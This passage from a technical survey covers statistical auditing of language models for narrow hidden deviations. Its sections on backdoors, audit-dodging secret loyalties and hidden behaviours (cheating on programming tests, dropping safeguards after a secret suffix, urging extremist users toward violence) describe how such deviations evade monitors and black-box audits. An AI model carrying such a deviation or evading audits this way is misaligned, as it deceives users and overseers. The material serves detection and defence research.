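Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers to undo their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. They then measured toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, and it detected larger changes with fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

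A certified model may change in harmless ways, so the test has a tolerance, ε. The auditor divides the multiplier by e^ε at every step, so the wealth grows only if the network can separate the two sets of scores by more than ε on average. For toxicity, the researchers set ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and describing code. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected every one in every run at low tolerances.

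They also tested translation, setting the tolerance to the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23, a multilingual model of the same size, after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. Aya-23 was the better translator, so the difference it detected was an improvement. With larger versions of both models, worked examples helped so much that the difference between the models fell within the tolerance, and the test did not distinguish them in up to 600 prompts.

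The weak point of the method is choosing the tolerance, ε. The estimated distance between two models kept rising as the researchers trained the network on more data, so the same pair can be inside or outside the tolerance depending on how the auditor measured the distance.

The tolerance also determines whether the test can detect a change confined to a narrow slice. In the running example, if the score is whether the grader flags the response, the distance between the reference and the deployed assistant is less than 0.00069. This is well below the tolerance of 0.0038, so the test would count the hidden endorsements as acceptable variation, no matter how many prompts the auditor sent. With no tolerance, the auditor would need to send each model about 258,000 prompts to detect them, even with the best possible bets from the start.

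Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to detect highly isolated changes, and they attribute this to framing the problem as a hypothesis test. That explanation seems too broad, because the weakness comes from pooling all prompts into one score, which a hypothesis test doesn't have to do.

### Betting on many slices at once

The auditor can avoid pooling by keeping a separate wealth for each slice. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies this design for k parallel streams of data, each with one new observation per round. A stream could be a hospital, a group of patients or, for a language model, a topic. The null hypothesis is that the system behaves as intended in every stream.

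The simplest rule is again a Bonferroni correction, in which the auditor rejects when the largest wealth reaches k/α. That threshold is 20,000 for the 1,000 equal slices of the running example. Suppose the auditor bets in every slice that the flag rate is 70% instead of 1%. A flag then multiplies a slice's wealth by 70 and any other response multiplies it by 0.30, so three flags within five responses are just enough to reject. This is the same rule as in the fixed design, but the auditor no longer has to stop at five responses. If the third flag comes too late, a fourth within nine responses is also enough. The hearing-aid slice reaches the threshold after 4.5 rounds on average, or about 4,500 responses across all slices.

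Monitoring many slices lengthens each test only modestly, because the evidence required grows with the logarithm of the number of slices. Testing a single slice requires ln(20) = 3.0 units of evidence, and testing one among 1,000 requires ln(20,000) = 9.9, which takes roughly three times as long to accumulate.

The auditor can also combine the wealths. The table gives the leading terms of the upper bounds Bharti and colleagues prove on the average wait, when there are many streams and α is small.

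| Rule | Rejects when this reaches 1/α | One stream deviates | All streams deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Largest wealth divided by k | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | Average wealth | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | Product of all wealths | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | Half the average plus half the product | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

The product detects violations quickly when every stream contributes some evidence, but it cannot realistically detect a violation confined to a single narrow slice. In the running example, one unflagged response in each of ten conforming slices would multiply the product by less than 0.00001, wiping out any evidence from the hearing-aid slice. The product also requires the streams to be independent, which overlapping slices are not.

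When only one slice deviates, the balanced rule needs slightly more evidence than the average alone. It assigns half the initial wealth to the average, so the hearing-aid slice would need about 7% more evidence.

Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams. When 1% of them deviated, the Bonferroni, average and balanced rules rejected within about 350 rounds, while the product rule had not rejected after 1,000. When 75% deviated, the product and balanced rules were fastest, usually rejecting within 50 rounds. The researchers then tested a medical image classifier that was noticeably biased on eight of ten kinds of image. The product and balanced rules detected this bias soonest. After the researchers corrected the classifier's predictions for every kind except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average rules were fastest, with the balanced rule close behind.

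An auditor looking for one unknown slice can use the average or the balanced rule, but a rejection under either rule shows only that some slice deviates. To name the hearing-aid slice with the same 5% guarantee, the auditor should wait until that slice's own wealth reaches 20,000.

### Choosing queries in light of earlier answers

When human testers notice an odd reply, they usually ask more questions of the same kind rather than spreading their prompts evenly over 1,000 topics. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this while controlling false alarms. The null hypothesis is that no subgroup fails. A subgroup is any set of inputs above a chosen minimum share, and it fails if its average score is below a chosen threshold. Before each query, the auditor uses everything learned so far to pick a subgroup, bets that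 it fails, and then draws a random input from it.

If the null hypothesis is true, every slice meets the threshold, so no way of choosing among slices can make the bets profitable on average. Suppose the specification sets a ceiling of 2% on the flag rate in every slice, and the auditor bets that the rate in a suspicious slice is 50%. A flag multiplies the auditor's wealth by 25, and any other response multiplies it by 0.51. The auditor first sends two prompts about mattresses. The grader flags neither response, and the wealth falls from 1 to 0.26. The auditor then sends two prompts about hearing aids, and the grader flags both responses. The first flag raises the wealth to 6.5 and the second raises it to 163, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

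The auditor doesn't need to correct further for the number of topics, because they already lost three-quarters of the wealth on the wrong guess about mattresses. The guarantee fails if the auditor leaves out the wrong guesses, or counts the strange reply that first raised suspicion as if they had bet on it.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language-model pipeline extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories from the text of each query alone, without knowing what the categories were. In a second experiment, which simulated errors on science questions, an auditor that already knew the failing subgroup needed only 15 to 25 answers to reject the null hypothesis.

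These subgroups all had to hold at least 5% of inputs. In the running example, the worst subgroup of that size consists of the hearing-aid prompts and 49 times as many others, and its flag rate is only 2.4%. With a ceiling of 3%, the null hypothesis would be true. Sending only hearing-aid prompts would not help the auditor, because the null hypothesis covers only subgroups of at least 5% and these prompts make up 0.1% of inputs.

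The auditor can lower the minimum to 0.1% and the bets remain valid, but the auditor then has to find the slice. The science experiment allowed at most 250 answers, and 250 random prompts would probably miss the hearing-aid slice, so the search would depend on a complaint or a good guess.

#### When may the auditor stop and pass the model?

Zhou and colleagues set up a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's search will succeed. Under this hypothesis, from some point within a budget of m queries, the auditor samples only from failing subgroups. Rejecting it means the model passes the audit.

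They prove that, before the query budget is spent, no anytime-valid test can usefully reject the hypothesis that the auditor would find a failing subgroup within that budget. Suppose the budget is 40 queries and the first 39 responses are clean. An auditor who would never find a failing subgroup and one who would find it with the fortieth query could both have produced this record. A test that limits false passes to 5% in the second case can therefore pass the model before the fortieth query at most 5% of the time in the first, which is no better than ignoring the responses and passing models at random 5% of the time.

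The auditor can stop early to fail a model but not to pass it. To pass a model, the auditor must first spend the whole budget, then start a new series of bets that the subgroups it is choosing meet the threshold. A pass applies only to that auditor's way of searching. In the experiments, auditors who sampled evenly from known subgroups often passed models that had a failing subgroup. The two null hypotheses become exact opposites only if the budget grows without limit and the auditor is sure to find a failing subgroup whenever one exists.

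### How long does the result of an audit last?

A valid result describes the model tested, and that model may not stay in service for long. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, and each result counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether a commercial language model stays the same for that long.

In a September 2025 test, four models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, with only the founder's name and university changing between prompts. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only one still available in the same way. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts under the same dated model name.

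A joint test of nine effects, such as the advantage of having attended an elite university, found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). The elite-university advantage had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. But the 5,400 prompts used only 36 names, and responses to the same name are correlated. When the analysis accounted for this and corrected for multiple tests, none of the nine changes was individually significant.

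The evidence for a change is moderate. The joint test uses a standard formula that tends to reject too often when there are few groups, whereas Facchini used a more careful resampling method for the individual effects. A further run five weeks later showed no detectable change, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation. But the 2025 records do not include the model name the server reported, so the original model can be identified only from the program that sent the requests.

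The study separates two ways a result can go out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering a safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces the model. For instance, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. Facchini could not tell from the responses alone which kind of drift had affected GPT-4.1.

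The replacements for the four original models still favoured founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. The older DeepSeek model mainly gave them more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often, with a gap in funding rates of 33 percentage points instead of 7. An auditor who relied on the earlier finding would look for the bias mainly in the amounts awarded rather than in the funding rates.

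Providers promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and none of the contracts in the study guarantees that a model will stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise and practice, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. The study recommends that every response identify the exact model version and that a change of model trigger a new audit. This would help with replacements, which usually have a public date, but not with version drift. OpenAI says it changes its serving configuration a few times a year, but the documents in the study give no dates for those changes.

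### Watching for a change at an unknown time

If the provider doesn't announce changes to the model, the auditor has to keep sampling, and a single series of bets is poorly suited to this. After 200 responses from a conforming model, two of them flagged, the bet on a 5% flag rate would leave a wealth of 0.007. If the provider then changed the model and the flag rate rose to 5%, the auditor would need about 120 more responses to bring the wealth back to its starting value of 1.

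The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, developed in the 1960s, solves this by adding one new unit of wealth before every response:

new total = (1 + old total) × multiplier.

The most recent units have lost little when the change occurs. But the guarantee is weaker. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α, false alarms are at least 1/α responses apart on average, so a threshold of 20 would allow an average of one false alarm every 20 responses. A continuous monitor needs a much higher threshold.

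Suppose the provider fixes the hearing-aid fault, and the auditor sends one hearing-aid prompt a day in case it returns. With a bet on 70% and a threshold of 10,000, a false alarm would occur at most once every 27 years on average. If the fault came back, the test would normally raise an alarm after three flags, which would take four or five days.

This calculation requires a known slice and a known flag rate. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs neither. Before each new text arrives, the system proposes a feature that may have become more common. A language model can suggest this feature in words, based on earlier texts. The system then compares the feature's value in the new text with its average in a calibration set collected before monitoring began. On three real datasets, including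 records from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected changes sooner than monitors with a fixed measure and the same false-alarm level.

The researchers report that 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments, but that would be far too few for rare violations. If 1% of responses are flagged, a set of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no flags. The monitor would then treat every mistaken flag as a sign of change, and false alarms would come sooner than the threshold is meant to allow.

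## Can a deliberately hidden deviation be found from samples alone?

So far the hearing-aid slice has been narrow by chance, but someone who can alter the model could narrow it deliberately to hide the endorsements. They could make the assistant promote the brand only when a person asks about hearing aids and also mentions a particular pension fund. If one hearing-aid question in a thousand mentions the fund, the slice's share of prompts falls from 0.1% to one in a million. An auditor who draws random prompts and has people check every flag would then need about 4.3 million prompts for a 95% chance of finding a real violation. The test of the overall flag rate would need about 257 billion prompts for each model.

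Sorting prompts by topic no longer helps much. Only one hearing-aid prompt in a thousand meets the condition, so the flag rate for that topic is 1.069%, the same as the rate for all traffic in the original example. To isolate the slice, the auditor would have to cross the 1,000 topics with a second list of, say, 1,000 personal details. Testing five prompts in each of the million combinations would take five million prompts. The Bonferroni correction would then require four flags out of five, and the test would have 53% power if the second list included the pension fund.

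The condition can also be a phrase that no ordinary user would write. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies triggers such as "Quartz ledger:", which one small model splits into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. A prompt distribution based on real traffic gives this one almost no probability, so two models can match on every prompt the auditor is likely to send and still differ completely when the phrase appears.

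Someone who plants a deviation can also make the model behave well on prompts that nearly meet the condition that triggers it. An adaptive auditor, who follows up odd replies with similar questions, then gets no hint that a prompt is close to the trigger.

### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some behaviour planted in a model cannot be detected by any practical test of its answers. They study backdoors, which make a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves loans. The company builds in a backdoor, then sells applicants a tiny change that guarantees approval, such as a different last digit in the amount requested.

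The proof relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no feasible computation can do.

If none of the auditor's prompts carries a valid signature, the altered model's responses have the same distribution as the original's. A statistical test's power can therefore exceed its significance level by at most the auditor's chance of forging a signature, which is negligible. This holds for any test statistic, any division of inputs into slices and any adaptive way of choosing prompts, even if the auditor has the original model for comparison.

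The theorem assumes that the signature scheme is secure, that the attacker can rebuild the model freely, and that the auditor has limited computing power, has no key, and sees only the model's answers. It concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than models that write text.

The theorem also requires someone with the key to put the signature into the input, and this condition matters more for conformity testing. Covert advertising aimed at ordinary shoppers must respond to what shoppers write, and an auditor can write the same things. Such a deviation may be very hard to find, but the theorem applies to it only if an accomplice adds signatures to the shoppers' messages on their way to the model.

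If the auditor obtained one triggering input, sending it to both models would expose the backdoor. That input would not help the auditor find others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a person who has seen signed inputs cannot make a new one.

They also prove a result about auditors who can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. For two simple kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. This proof needs different assumptions, namely that certain mathematical problems are hard. One remedy is for the client to supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure.

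### Judging one input at a time

Testing a model before deployment requires finding an input from the slice, whereas a monitor that runs while people use the model only has to detect whether it is misbehaving on the input a user supplies. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes the monitoring problem as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model.
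2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds an altered model that differs from the original on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input, or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

Choosing the trigger at random in the second step makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two models that differ on one input and call either the original. The defender would have no way to tell which answer was normal.

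With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly

max(½, 1 − C × VC × ε),

where C is a constant and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which models of the given kind can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The winning strategy is to train several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and take a majority vote. The small samples will probably miss the inputs on which the suspect was altered, so the new models learn the original behaviour. If they disagree with the suspect on the input in question, the defender raises an alarm.

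This guarantee helps the defender when the slice is very narrow, whereas sampling works better when the slice is wide. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work began, notes in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, ε would therefore have to be well below one in seven billion. The hearing-aid slice, at one in a thousand, is far too wide for the guarantee. ARC adds, however, that such bounds are notoriously weak and that learning often works better in practice.

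A defender with realistic computing power has no general guarantee of finding a hidden deviation. Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a general-purpose program so well that an efficient defender does barely better than guessing, even when shown the trigger. An efficient defender can detect backdoors in simpler programs, such as small decision trees, if inputs are uniformly distributed.

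ARC doubts that the voting strategy would work against a model that had itself learned to behave well in training and misbehave once deployed. The trigger would then depend on the model's own reasoning instead of chance, and newly trained copies might learn to do the same. Even a successful monitor, which could stop a covert endorsement when a customer asked for advice, could not establish beforehand that the model never makes one, which is what the auditor wants to know.

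### An audit of models with a secret loyalty

The theorems describe the worst case. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried ordinary auditing methods on models they had given a secret loyalty, a disposition to advance an unnamed politician's interests without disclosing it. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like standard assistants.

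The researchers built three such models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In 200 new conversations that met the condition, the models showed the behaviour 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. The rate was between 1.5% and 2.5% in conversations about the same politician without the extreme intent, and at most 1% when the extremist supported a different politician. On ordinary chats, the models' word choices barely differed from those of the original Qwen models, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) below 0.006 nats per token.

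Auditors had five levels of knowledge. They used five techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, each sent three times, for 30 responses per combination of technique, model and level. A response counted as a detection only if it revealed or displayed this particular loyalty. The researchers reviewed every response that a model grader flagged and found that about a third of the flags were mistakes. The table adds up the results for the three models at the first four levels.

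| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections in 450 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 |
| 3 | As in level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0 |
| 4 | As in level 2, plus the politician's name | 21 |

Direct questions produced 11 of the 21 detections at level 4, and no single technique succeeded on any model more than 17% of the time. A technique that found nothing in 30 attempts may still work occasionally, since one with a 5% success rate would find nothing in about a fifth of such sets. Many of the prompts also asked the model to disclose the behaviour and were not sampled from the slice, where the behaviour appeared in seven conversations out of ten.

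The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, and ran it 20 times per model and level. It never triggered the loyalty at the first three levels. At the fifth level, where Petri was told both the politician and the condition, reviewers saw the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations. But they also saw loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Extreme prompts can evidently draw extreme replies from a small model with no loyalty, so the fifth-level figures alone are weak evidence of one.

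Changing only the politician's name gave a better comparison. With the fixed prompts and full knowledge, detections occurred in 18% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses about its real beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% of its responses about four other politicians. In Petri's conversations, the beneficiary also stood out on three of four measures of harmful behaviour.

An auditor who has a description of the slice may still struggle to produce inputs from it. Three further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the researchers' own test conversations, but Petri, even when given full knowledge, triggered it in only 3 of 60. Lamerton and Roger think this suggests the behaviour they produced was especially narrow, and they expect that a well-resourced attacker could make one that activates more reliably.

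### Do narrow changes leave traces in ordinary behaviour?

An auditor could avoid searching for the slice if planting a deviation also changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggested that this can happen, and later work has detected such changes with far less data.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services report. These values vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers collect several replies at each of two times and average the log-probability of each token. They then run a permutation test using the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages as the statistic.

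The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five open models. The log-probability test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning (which adjusts all the weights) on real chats unrelated to the test prompt. It also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the Hamming test of Gao and colleagues needed half the weights to be removed. Over all the changes, the log-probability test scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the Hamming test. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, reported log-probabilities. Lighter fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, was also hard to detect with any method they tried.

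Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieve something similar with the text alone. They look for prompts on which the two most probable tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always picks its most probable token, so a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and visibly alter the replies. If one token is clearly ahead, the same change has no visible effect. To find tied prompts, they send random inputs three times each and keep those that get different replies. On most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

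The secretly loyal models are a harder case because their makers deliberately kept them close to the original on ordinary chats, but small differences add up over long responses. A divergence of 0.0043 nats per token means that each token contributes roughly 0.0043 units of evidence about which model wrote it. These units are on the same logarithmic scale as the bets in sequential testing, where a single test at the 5% level requires 3.0 units.

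| Loyal model | Divergence per token (nats) | Evidence in a 500-token response | Tokens needed for 3.0 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.0019 | 0.95 | about 1,600 |
| 7 billion | 0.0043 | 2.15 | about 700 |
| 32 billion | 0.0040 | 2.00 | about 750 |

In principle, then, two to four ordinary responses of this length could distinguish a loyal model from the original, even if none of the conversations involved politics. The calculation is rough because the researchers measured the divergence only from the original to the loyal model, and used text from real chats rather than text the models wrote themselves.

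It also describes the best possible test, which compares the probability of each token under both models. An auditor who can calculate those probabilities probably has both models' weights and could see directly that they differ. An auditor with only text has to use a general statistic, such as one based on the Hamming kernel, that may capture little of the difference. Differences in hardware or numerical precision could also have effects as large as the trace.

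A bigger difficulty, as with any equality test, is that a detected difference may not be a violation. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at six of the providers for which they give rates. Most production changes are probably routine, and the test cannot distinguish a change of graphics chip from a loyalty newly trained into the model.

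Tests for traces are therefore most useful when a provider claims that nothing has changed. An unexplained difference would then be a good reason to search individual slices again. If the deviation was already present when the auditor first sampled the model, there is no change to detect, and outsiders seldom have a clean copy of a proprietary model to compare it with.

### What access to weights and activations adds

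Khilar tries to read a trigger phrase from a model's weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted version from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement mostly reflects the original model, since two unrelated, harmless fine-tuned versions give token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in a few harmless versions and reports the token that stands out most at any of the places examined. Like the permuted maximum over slices, this comparison accounts for picking the largest of many values.

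In all 14 backdoored models in the main test, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger phrase. The models were small, with about 350 million parameters each, and had learned to agree with a user's wrong answer when the phrase appeared. An auditor who has recovered one of the phrase's tokens can try likely completions and confirm the backdoor in minutes, rather than search the 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences by sampling.

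An attacker who knew the method could defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also cites the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme, which found that weight analysis works best on smaller models and is much less reliable on large ones. A loyalty triggered by a user's extreme views is a further problem, because no single token identifies the trigger.

Activations, the values a model computes internally while processing a prompt, can help find conditions of that kind. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly miss the hidden condition, so the copy does not learn the behaviour it triggers. They then run both models on other prompts and look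 for ones where the activations still differ.

They tested 12 suspect models on 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by disagreement. The table shows five of the results. A score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first.

| Hidden behaviour | Score | Expected from a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats on programming tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix | 0.91 | 0.31 |
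| Gives slanted policy advice to people who claim a federal affiliation | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Censors sensitive political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The disagreement extends to prompts that are only related to the trigger. The researchers give the example of a model triggered by a message expressing love for Harry Potter. The statement "Hogwarts is a school of magic" would also stand out, although it does not meet the condition. Related prompts therefore give an auditor a hint about the trigger that the model's answers do not. The auditor can write new prompts on the highest-ranked subjects and test them as a short list of slices, correcting for perhaps ten tests instead of a million.

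These scores measure how well the method ranks topics in a model known to hide something. A clean model would also have a top-ranked topic, so the ranking alone does not control false alarms. The researchers also asked for a few of the prompt groups because they were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a pension fund. For DeepSeek, the result was only about one standard deviation better than chance.

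Haselhorst and colleagues report that their attacker could suppress the disagreement only by weakening the hidden behaviour. This attacker tried to keep the suspect model's activations close to the public model's, and other attacks may work better.

### What access to the training data adds

A slice that is very rare in real traffic may make up a much larger share of the training data, because the model has to learn the behaviour from that data. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of three training sets on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The rater had no information about the politician or the condition.

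| Share of training data that taught the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, taught the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are small, but a single confirmed conversation is enough to start an investigation. No fixed prompt had produced a detection on any of the models at the first three levels of knowledge.

This method also becomes less precise when harmful data is diluted. Across the three samples, the monitor gave the top rating to about 41% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the others. If it performed equally well when only 0.1% of the data were harmful, about one in 50 flagged conversations would be harmful. Reading 50 conversations is still far easier than sending millions of prompts, but it helps only if the harmful ones look harmful. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to use training data that appears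 innocent, which reading would not expose. The method also requires the developer's cooperation, and a developer who planted the loyalty could withhold the relevant data.

### The case that the threat is tractable

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the impossibility theorems do not apply to backdoors installed only through the labels on training examples, which tell the model how to respond to each input. Training on these examples teaches the model to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could train a working detector the same way. If the distinction were too hard to learn from those examples, the attacker could not have taught it to the model.

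In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko compared two secret trigger rules. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. These results do not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers instead tamper with the model or the randomness of its training. The experiments tested whether the defender can reconstruct a trigger rule, not whether the defender can discover that one exists. Reconstruction requires labelled examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an incident, and random sampling may never provide one.

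Another reply is that the purpose of a deviation can guide the search for it. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that because a secret loyalty must favour a specific party, defenders have a starting point that they lack against misbehaviour with no particular beneficiary. An auditor can list the people and organisations most likely to corrupt a model, then check whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable ones.

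The audit's own figures suggest that a larger search could find the loyalty at level 3, where the auditor knows the condition but not the politician. The auditor could apply the three-in-five rule from the search over topics to five conversations about each of 500 politicians, or 2,500 conversations in total. If the behaviour appears in 1% of conversations about the wrong politicians and 70% of those about the right one, the chance of any false alarm is about 0.5% and the power is again 84%. The lack of detections at level 3 is therefore partly due to the small number and the kind of prompts used, not only to how well the loyalty was hidden.

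The estimate depends on the auditor's ability to write conversations that meet the condition. If the behaviour appeared in 40% of these conversations, as it did for two of the models when Petri had full knowledge, the test's power would fall to 32%. The auditor would also need to run the same conversations on an untrained model, because the smallest untrained model readily produced loyal-looking replies.

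An auditor who doesn't know the condition has to search far more widely. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition, but consider a brute-force search impractical. At 20 conversations per combination, 500 politicians and 100 conditions would take a million conversations. They recommend starting with the beneficiaries who have the strongest motive and means. An auditor who listed only politicians would still miss a loyalty to a company, such as a hearing-aid manufacturer.

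## What does a passed test show?

An ordinary equality test passes a model whenever it fails to reject the hypothesis that the model behaves like the reference. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 random prompts to each of the two models in the running example and compares their overall flag rates at the 5% level. A conforming model passes 95% of the time. The assistant that promotes hearing aids passes 93% of the time, which means the test has only 7% power against it. If the auditor initially thought the deployed model was equally likely to be either one, a pass should raise the probability of conformity from 50% to 50.5%. With 266,000 prompts per model, the assistant would pass only 20% of the time, and a pass would raise the probability to 83%.

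A pass is evidence against a particular deviation only if the test had the power to detect it. A small sample, an erratic grader or a statistic unrelated to the rule makes a deviating model less likely to fail, so a provider who wants a pass has a reason to prefer weak tests.

### Making the model earn a pass

The auditor can remove this incentive by reversing the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that the violation rate is at or above a ceiling, and the model passes only if the auditor can reject it. A small sample makes passing harder, and a model at or above the ceiling passes at most 5% of the time.

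Suppose people confirm k violations in n independent random prompts. The exact upper bound U, with 95% confidence, is the violation rate at which k or fewer violations would occur exactly 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. The model passes if U is below the ceiling. With no violations, the equation shrinks to (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

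U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from ln(20), which is 2.996.

Demanding a spotless record keeps the sample small but fails many good models. The table shows the options for a ceiling of 0.1%.

| Violations allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 87% |
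| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% |

The auditor has to choose a row before sampling, because moving to a later row after seeing a violation would give the model a second chance to pass.

### Two clean records

An auditor who sends 3,000 random prompts and finds no violation can say with 95% confidence that the overall violation rate is below about 0.1%. The model could still fail on every prompt in a slice of about that size. If hearing-aid prompts make up 0.1% of all prompts, a model that breaks the rule on all of them and nowhere else would show no violations in 5% of such tests. If they make up 0.05%, it would show none in 22% of such tests.

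This assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If a grader catches only 70% of them and people check what it flags, the bound on the true rate rises to 0.14%, and the assistant has a 12% chance of having no violations found.

The same 3,000 prompts give tighter bounds for wider slices, provided the auditor named those slices in advance. The last column of the next table gives the bound for each slice, assuming that the sample contains the expected number of prompts from the slice and that none leads to a violation.

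| Slice share | Prompts expected in the slice | Upper bound on the slice's violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63% |

The bound of 9.5% for 30 prompts also applies to the audit of secretly loyal models, which collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. If none of the 30 reveals the loyalty, the auditor can say that the technique reveals it less than 9.5% of the time. This bound covers only that way of prompting and doesn't limit how often the loyalty appears when its condition is met. The bound may also be too low, because the 30 responses came from ten prompts sent three times each. If the outcome depended entirely on the prompt, the auditor would have only ten independent observations, and the bound would be 26%.

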